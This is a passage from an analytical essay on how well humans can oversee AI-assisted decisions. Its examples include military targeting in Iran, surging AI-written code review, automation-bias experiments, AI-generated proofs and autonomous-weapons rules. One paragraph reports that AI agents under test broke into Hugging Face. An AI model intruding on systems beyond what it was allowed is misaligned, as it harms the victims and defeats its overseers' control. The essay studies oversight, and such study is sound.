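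Faster processing can give people more time. An American general credited AI with cutting the time it takes to deliver threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to a few seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Earlier warnings give pilots more time to act. Target reviewers could also have more time if commanders kept the number of targets fixed and used the hours saved for checking.

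In Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the gain to hit more targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that, according to officials, the pace left less time to complete checks before approval. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target was "exceedingly small". Neither account gives a figure in minutes. Earlier experience also doesn't suggest that speed by itself leads to more care. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

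On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The military's targeting database still listed the site as a naval facility. An intelligence analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The people who approved the strike could have spent another hour reading the target file without finding the analyst's note.

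They might have used the hour to look for evidence outside the file. Commercial satellite images from 2017 and 2018 showed walls between the school and the military compound, a football field and brightly painted buildings, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. The Pentagon had teams assigned to look for civilians near targets, but staff cuts had reduced them, and no team member reviewed Minab. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that some staff at the responsible command expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence.

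Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. So some of the staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

Haste cannot be the whole explanation, because the military reviewed the same building several more times after 2019, with no air campaign under way, and nobody corrected the database. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing procedures. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, so the account of what went wrong still depends mostly on anonymous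 officials.

### Approving code without comment

Armies and insurers rarely publish how much their reviewers read, but software companies keep unusually good records of it. This is because a programmer normally submits each change as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on and approve before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI.

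The company met the goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The requests also grew longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its former level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

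Over the same period, the share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half of all requests still got a human approval without a comment. Automated review grew from about 19% of requests to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, as one would expect if people had reached the limit of how much they could read closely. Some changes need no comment, however, so a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

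If these percentages apply to the same months as the 3.1-fold increase in volume, humans reviewed well over twice as many requests as before but a smaller share of the total, and the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

This is easy to miss in the company's headline figures. The merge rate, the share of requests the company accepted, stayed roughly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%. But the merge rate doesn't measure whether reviewers made the right decisions, since an office whose officers approved every recommendation unread would also have a steady approval rate.

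The revert rate, the share of requests that undid an earlier change, is better evidence because it depends on what happened after approval, and it fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against a sudden collapse in quality. They don't show that review still works, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, and the measures miss code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught some problems that people no longer looked for, but the study didn't test this directly.

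He and colleagues also found that close reading didn't get faster. AI-written requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than comparable requests by the same author. The slowest tenth of requests with a written human comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by having people closely review a smaller share of its code. It adopted AI enthusiastically and with unlimited budgets, so the size of the shift may not be typical.

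Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a minority of very productive contributors accounted for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

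AI agents can also leave records that are too long for anyone to read promptly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At thirty seconds each, the ten benefits officers would need almost ten working days to read them all, even if they divided the work. The attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It is unclear from these dates whether OpenAI already held the messages that week. If it did, it had formal access to evidence that nobody had read. If it recovered them only later, it did not yet have even formal access.

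### Hours in which nothing happens

More time per decision would have helped in many of these cases, but it does not always help someone who monitors a system for a rare problem. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines on long patrols. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour session.

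Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about its cause. Some think monitoring is so dull that attention drifts, which would favour giving the overseer more to do. Others think it is hard mental work that wears people out, which would favour giving her less.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. They could look at each image for as long as they liked, but they gave up sooner when they rarely found anything.

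Suppose the benefits office shows each refusal on the officer's screen for an hour, then sends it automatically. She can open any file and stop any letter. One refusal in 200 is wrong, and she watches the list for six hours. She has far more time to stop each mistake than she had under the three-minute rule, but she may still miss it because nothing prompts her to open that file. We can't tell from the laboratory results how often this would happen, because her task is more varied than watching a clock. But Mackworth found that volunteers who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches kept up their early performance, so the length of her shift at the screen may matter as well as the time she has for each case.

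## Understanding and expertise: what a person can conclude from the evidence

Even with a whole afternoon for each claim, the benefits officer would let some wrong refusals through. She might read every page without seeing what it implies, or follow the system's reasoning without knowing that it conflicts with the rules. Experiments suggest that giving people more information, such as an explanation of each recommendation, often fails to improve their judgment and sometimes makes it worse.

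### The system, its reasons and the case

An overseer may need to understand the system's general limits, the reasons for a particular output and the facts of the case. Suppose the system refuses a man's claim. The overseer may need to know that the system gets one in ten claims involving illness wrong, that it refused this claim because it matched his resignation letter to the rule against paying people who leave a job voluntarily, and that he resigned because he was too ill to work.

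The officer can know any one of these things without knowing the other two. She can learn from the error rate that claims like this deserve a harder look, but not which one in ten is wrong. The system's reason sounds sensible, because the man did resign. But if she knows the facts and the rules, she can correct the refusal without knowing how the system works. So for a single decision the facts of the case matter most, and the system's limits and reasons are useful mainly for deciding which facts to check.

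Much of the research on making AI understandable tries to give people the reasons for an output, in the hope that they will notice when the reasons make no sense.

### A visible formula and an odd apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this hope in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model that used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, for all but one of them, the same predictions, so differences in people's estimates came from the way the researchers presented the model.

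In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, although following the model would have made them more accurate.

People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting a large mistake. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. They stayed closer to this price than people who didn't see a formula. The researchers invented the apartment, so it had no true price, but few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom home.

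The effect appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices. It disappeared in a third experiment with 1,000 people, who estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In a fourth experiment with 800 people, it returned among those who weren't warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference among them.

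Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much detail that they overlooked what was odd about the apartment. The fourth experiment and a later analysis of the first two are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In that analysis, people who saw the longer, eight-feature formula did worst even on ordinary apartments.

The formula contained what people needed to predict the mistake. Anyone who thinks about $350,000 per bathroom can work out that the model will fail on a small apartment with three of them, and the researchers designed their test around this weakness. But participants also had to notice the three bathrooms, which every version showed on screen. They had formal access to the system's limits, its reasons and the facts of the case, but attending to the first two seems to have distracted them from the third. The participants were laypeople paid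 a flat fee, and a professional valuer might well have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

### Explanations that persuade

Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all of these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. In such a study, an explanation could improve decisions simply by getting people to agree more often with the AI, since it was more accurate than they were.

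They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people would gain little by agreeing with it blindly. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

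On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate with the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% accurate when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The difference between 89% and 88% was not statistically significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. This made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects mostly cancelled out in the average. On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for a person to see.

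Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tried highlights chosen by a human, but these didn't significantly improve on the AI's own. They also showed people the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. One possible reason is that a person who suspects an answer is wrong still has to work out the right one. The benefits officer may have doubts when she sees the resignation letter and the doctor's letter side by side, but she can resolve them only if she knows how the rules treat illness.

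These experiments used older AI whose explanations were highlighted words or a couple of sentences. A current language model can write a fluent page about each claim and answer questions about it. That could help an officer who asks the right questions, but it could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the second possibility plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

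### When adding a person helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

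People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to these results.

What did matter was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, on both of which the AI was 73% accurate:

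| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own. This hypothesis would explain why extra information about the AI's reasoning helps so little. If the task is about birds, for example, an explanation doesn't give a person the knowledge of birds they need to judge it.

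The results varied widely between experiments, and most came from laboratory tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. The AI systems were also weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, a person's involvement will lower average accuracy on more tasks as AI systems improve. An overseer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if she prevents the few errors that do most harm, but she would have to be able to recognise those errors.

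### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Researchers can test expertise more directly in medicine, by giving beginners and specialists the same wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

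In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI markings and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal, AI hidden | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal, AI shown |
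|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions on the mammograms were right, but their accuracy differed when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced group then gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right might wrongly conclude that an inexperienced reader could check it as well as a specialist.

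The size of these drops reflects both the harm of bad advice and the help of good advice, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the results might be different with a real product that rarely errs.

The aneurysm study makes a cleaner comparison because it compares each reader's judgment with and without the AI. Inexperienced readers were again the most easily misled, but very experienced readers were no less likely to rate a scan normal when they saw the AI's false alarm. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that false alarms don't mislead specialists. A 2026 review for sonographers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, reports that in studies of chest X-rays, clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers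 had told them the system was unreliable. They knew the system's general limits but couldn't, or didn't, apply that knowledge to the particular image.

AI advice can also change how confident people are without making them look at the evidence again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes said they had changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. In such a case, a hospital's records would show the doctor and the AI agreeing with high confidence, even though the doctor's confidence came from the AI.

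People can also trust the machine too little, as they did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. An overseer can make both mistakes, accepting a wrong recommendation on one claim and overruling a right one on the next. More caution about AI in general would lead her to accept fewer wrong recommendations but overrule more right ones. Expertise in the task can reduce both mistakes, since it helps her tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

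### Knowing about AI and knowing the job

Training in AI may also improve judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

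The probability that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those in the middle of the range, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because half of the advice was right. In the practice rounds people averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely more than they would have got by guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

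*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up that examines errors directly, compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people of similar age who had done the same task in the earlier survey. It concentrates on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture. Kahn and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that when the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public abandoned a correct answer to follow it 18.2% of the time, and cadets 8.3%.

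The evidence doesn't show that the cadets' greater AI training explains the difference between them and the public. Once the researchers accounted for group, neither scores for knowledge and experience of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, though the cadets had averaged 77% in practice and the public 52%. The difference could come from military training, motivation or something else about people who attend West Point. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

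Kahn and colleagues did find one sign that the cadets made better use of information about the system. Both groups had the same description of the adviser's reliability, but the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing. For the matched members of the public, the adviser's testing status made almost no difference.

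The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is harder to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, and the calculation includes roughly as many rounds as there were easier rounds with any AI advice, correct or not. Many of these "rejections" were therefore probably people keeping a first answer that matched the AI's advice.

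### Narrowing the choice

A system could help an overseer who lacks expertise by ruling out bad options. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested this with 274 people, most of whom presumably had little experience with drones. They watched videos of a delivery drone's flights and had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions in each of ten emergencies. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the remaining actions always included a correct one.

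Only the group with a single action made significantly better decisions. People with two actions did no better than people with six, even though the AI had removed four wrong actions. This is probably because the AI removed the least suitable actions first, and people may not have chosen those anyway. They still needed expertise to tell the right action from a plausible wrong one, and the AI didn't help them with that.

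The single-action group was also the only one that felt less responsible for a crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. This kind of support therefore improved decisions only when it left people almost nothing to decide. Participants could reject every action the AI left available, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. If an AI had left only a dangerous action, most people with so little experience would probably have chosen it.

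The results also show why an overseer's sense of responsibility is poor evidence that she understands what she is doing. People with two, four or six actions felt more responsible than the single-action group but made worse decisions. It is reasonable for people to feel responsible for a choice that is really theirs, but an employer cannot infer from that feeling whether they can choose well.

### Mathematics that few people can check

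So far, somebody has known the right answer even if the overseer didn't, but this is no longer true when an AI produces work at or beyond the limit of what experts know. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and anyone with an internet connection could read them in full. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

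Very few people could judge the manuscripts, which cover many specialised fields. A mathematician who can check a proof in number theory may be unable to follow one in operator algebras. Experts usually need months or years to review major results, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out. OpenAI had published attempts at ten research problems in February, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

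The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. Schoolchildren learn what both signs mean, but a reader has to follow the argument to tell which one is correct on a given line.

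Formal access for everyone can also help people who lack the expertise to check the evidence themselves. If one qualified reader finds a mistake in a public manuscript and the publisher records the correction, thousands of unqualified readers benefit. The benefits officer can't rely on other readers to find mistakes, because her files are confidential and nobody else is likely to read them.

An independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power, but International Business Times reports that it published neither the prompts nor the model's name. A mathematician can check a proof without these details but would need them to find out how the model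 behaves in general, such as which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong.

### What a proof checker settles

A computer can do part of the checking. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a proof that software can verify. The proof must state every definition and step in full, and the software accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", which makes the software accept a claim for the time being, but a finished proof has no gaps. OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, together with a 249-page manuscript, and the Lean versions had no gaps, according to Quartz (2026).

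Someone who can't follow a proof can still run proof-checking software and learn that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, this turns something most readers would otherwise have to take on trust into hard information. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, so it works equally well for a famous mathematician, an unknown student and an AI.

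But somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for the counting numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A theorem that uses this operation may be true in Lean but false in the sense a reader has in mind. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which makes almost any theorem about the things it defines true but useless. Lean would accept the proofs in both cases. An expert has to read the statement and its definitions closely to catch such a mismatch, but she can skip the proof. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it requires the same knowledge of the field.

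Techno-Science notes that a Lean check also does not show that a result is new or that the question is important. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI explained that people had helped prepare the August manuscripts and Lean proofs, and it took responsibility for their correctness. So people remained answerable for arguments that the model had generated, while software did much of the checking.

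According to Techno-Science, about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version soon after publication. OpenAI said that results without one could contain errors. Most of the main results therefore still depended on expert readers to check them.

The benefits office could use a similar check, a program that verifies that each refusal follows from the recorded facts and the agency's rules. It would catch a refusal that cites a rule which doesn't apply to resignations. But if the record says only that the man resigned, and the programmer left out the exception for illness, the program would approve the refusal of his claim. The officer would no longer have to check the logic, and could spend her time on the parts that require her expertise, finding out whether the record is complete and whether the program contains the right rules. Benefits law is also less exact than mathematics,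 so a program can't settle whether an illness was serious enough to count as a good reason to leave.

### The reasons a model writes down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI released shortened summaries of such reasoning for ten groups of its results. In general, a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its output. The model generates the reasoning text too, so that text can leave out something that influenced the answer, or give a plausible argument for an answer the model would have produced anyway.

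This hardly matters for a proof, because the argument's validity doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. It matters more for the man who resigned. Suppose the system writes that the rules bar payment because he left voluntarily, but the deciding factor was actually his file's resemblance to earlier refused claims involving the same employer. The officer can still check the written reason by looking at why he resigned, find that he was ill and correct the decision.

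The officer can't safely draw conclusions about the system from the written explanation. She might report that the system overlooks illness, and the agency might fix that while claims from the same employer continued to go wrong. To find out what the output depends on, someone has to change the file and run it again, for instance changing only the employer's name. If the recommendation changes, the employer's name affected it, regardless of the reasons given in the explanation. An officer who sees one file and one explanation can't make that comparison, however well she knows benefits law.

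## What weapons rules ask the human to know

Unlike the benefits officer, who knows whose claim she is deciding, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this is because the weapon, once a person activates it, attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target. People who write rules for such weapons therefore have to decide what the operator should know instead.

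### Four proposals and an American directive

Article 36's three requirements of 2013 dealt mainly with availability. They included neither time nor training.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) added a test of how much information is enough. On their account, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Good design, testing and training must also give them effective control over the weapon.

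How much information the human needs depends on the attack, because the information must be enough to judge whether that attack is lawful. A captain firing at a warship on the open sea needs to know much less than an officer firing at a car in a town. The training requirement also means that the human needs some expertise. Horowitz and Scharre require time only indirectly, since a conscious decision takes at least a moment, and they set no minimum.

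Roff and Moyes, whose 2016 paper described the operator without "cognitive clarity", made timing an explicit requirement. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the technology, the context and the outcome the user wants; timely human judgment and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. "Timely" most naturally means soon enough to make a difference. An operator who vetoes an attack after two seconds has acted in time, but may not have had time to find out whether the veto was right.

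Sharkey's 2018 guidelines for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control are much stricter. The commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area when she starts a specific attack, and must be able to notice and respond to any change since she planned it. She must take an active mental part in the attack and have a quick way to suspend it. She must also have enough time to deliberate about the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack may damage.

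Of these four proposals, only Sharkey's secures time to review a single attack. It would rule out a weapon that searches for targets for hours after launch, because nobody can have full awareness of an attack whose place and time the weapon will determine later. Sharkey intends this, but his conditions would also be hard to meet in missile defence, where the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide.

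Armies did not have to follow any of these proposals, but American forces and weapons developers must follow the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an internal order. The 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate, but some of its other requirements are more definite. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. Commanders and operators must be trained in what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.

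The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. This rule involves the operator when a mission goes beyond its plan, but sets no minimum time to look at a target when the mission goes to plan. An "operator-supervised" weapon must let a person intervene in time to prevent unacceptable damage, which could mean within a few seconds for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The directive exempts certain defensive systems of this kind from its special review by senior officials.

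### The UN draft of December 2025

Governments have discussed international rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch repeatedly revised a draft called the rolling text.

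The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under paragraph III.6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these systems comply with international law, particularly international humanitarian law (the law of war). This law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. The following clauses set out how states should ensure compliance, and who would have to know or do something.

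| Clause | What states should ensure or provide | Who has to know or act | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| III.7A | A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | "A human" | Expertise, by implication |
| III.7B | Effects that people can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | "Those responsible for their use" | Comprehension and power to act |
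| III.7C | No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | An unspecified human | Power to act |
| III.7D | Timely deactivation and/or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | Nobody in particular | Power to act, if a person can use it |
| IV.4 | An understanding of the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through testing, guidance and training | The chain of command and operators | Comprehension and expertise |
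| IV.6 | Measures against automation bias, "as much as possible" | Nobody in particular | Comprehension and expertise |
| V.3 | Understandable interfaces, guidance and training | "Personnel" | Comprehension and expertise |

The draft explicitly requires little of the operator. She must have guidance, training and instructions, and as one of the "personnel" she should get an interface she can understand. Anticipating what the weapon will do falls to "those responsible for their use", who may be commanders at a headquarters. This division can make sense, because a headquarters has intelligence staff and lawyers that a soldier in the field lacks.

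But an armed force could also satisfy the draft even if no one person were able to judge the attack. An engineer could know how often the sensors make mistakes, a lawyer could know the rules, and an analyst could know that a building has changed its use. In the Minab case an analyst did know something of that kind, but his note never reached the targeting database. The draft also has no clause that gives the operator information on the target area or on why the weapon selected an object, both of which Article 36 asked for in 2013.

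III.7D doesn't require a person to deactivate the weapon either. Because of the words "and/or", a weapon that switches itself off after an hour would comply even if nobody could stop it before then. The time limit reduces the harm, but someone who notices a school bus after twenty minutes still can't act on what she knows.

No clause in the draft guarantees time to review an individual attack. The word "timely" appears only in connection with deactivation. The likely reason is that the definition covers weapons that can attack without human approval. Software that only proposes targets falls outside it, so the draft wouldn't cover the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described with Lavender. Only the general law of war would apply to those. On the last afternoon of the talks, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, according to an automatic United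 Nations transcript. A weapon that can attack by itself would therefore seem to count even if its operators choose to approve every strike, but the draft sets no minimum review time for them either.

The clause on automation bias names no measure that would satisfy it. The experiments on explanations and training show that measures which seem likely to make people more critical of a machine often don't, and states that took the clause seriously would face the same problem. An "understandable" interface could also have this weakness. The people who saw the formula for apartment prices understood it fairly well but were worse at noticing the apartment on which it failed.

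### Limits on targets, area and duration

The most promising part of the draft for effective access is III.7B, which lets people make up for the missing review by restricting what the weapon can do. Suppose a commander wants to send out a weapon that searches for a certain type of missile launcher. She can't review each target, because the weapon will find its targets after launch. But she can study the area first and check that it contains no civilian vehicle that the sensors could mistake for a launcher. If she is right and nothing changes, she has in effect reviewed every possible attack in advance.

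Each limit makes this easier. Restricting the types of target gives her fewer things to look for, and a smaller area gives her less ground to study. A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage if she has missed something. A time limit matters because her information goes out of date.

Suppose that lorries which the sensors would mistake for a launcher enter the area at random, on average once every twelve hours. The probability that at least one arrives within t hours of her study is then:

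1 − e^(−t/12)

where e is about 2.718. It is about 8% for a mission of one hour, 39% for six hours and 86% for a full day. If the commander also doubles the area and twice as many lorries enter it, the figure for one hour rises to about 15%. So a review that was nearly complete in the morning may be worth little by the evening, even though the commander understood everything she saw.

A person who sets tight enough limits on a weapon may well know more about what it will attack than an analyst who approves each target in twenty seconds. She does her thinking beforehand, like the research leader who set rules for an AI agent that handled her correspondence. But she needs to know how the sensors fail, which takes realistic testing, and how civilians move through the area. In a town where hundreds of vehicles similar to the target come and go, no practical limit on how long the weapon operates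 would be short enough for her to know what it would attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, wants a further restriction that would reduce what the commander has to know. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argued for limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it may no longer be one when the weapon strikes. A commander who attacks only tanks doesn't have to keep track of who is using them. The December draft restricted the weapons to "military objects", but the July 2026 draft had no such restriction. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic use that didn't risk hitting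 civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

III.7B is weak because it contains no numbers. The ICRC pointed this out in the final session, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript that is not an official record. The measures set no maximum area or time, and by then the wording required only that users *can* limit the weapon, not that they do. The ICRC concluded that states shouldn't weaken a minimum that was already so general. The lack of numbers also means that a state could allow a province-wide mission of several days and claim to comply, as long as it maintained that its commanders could "adequately" anticipate the effects.

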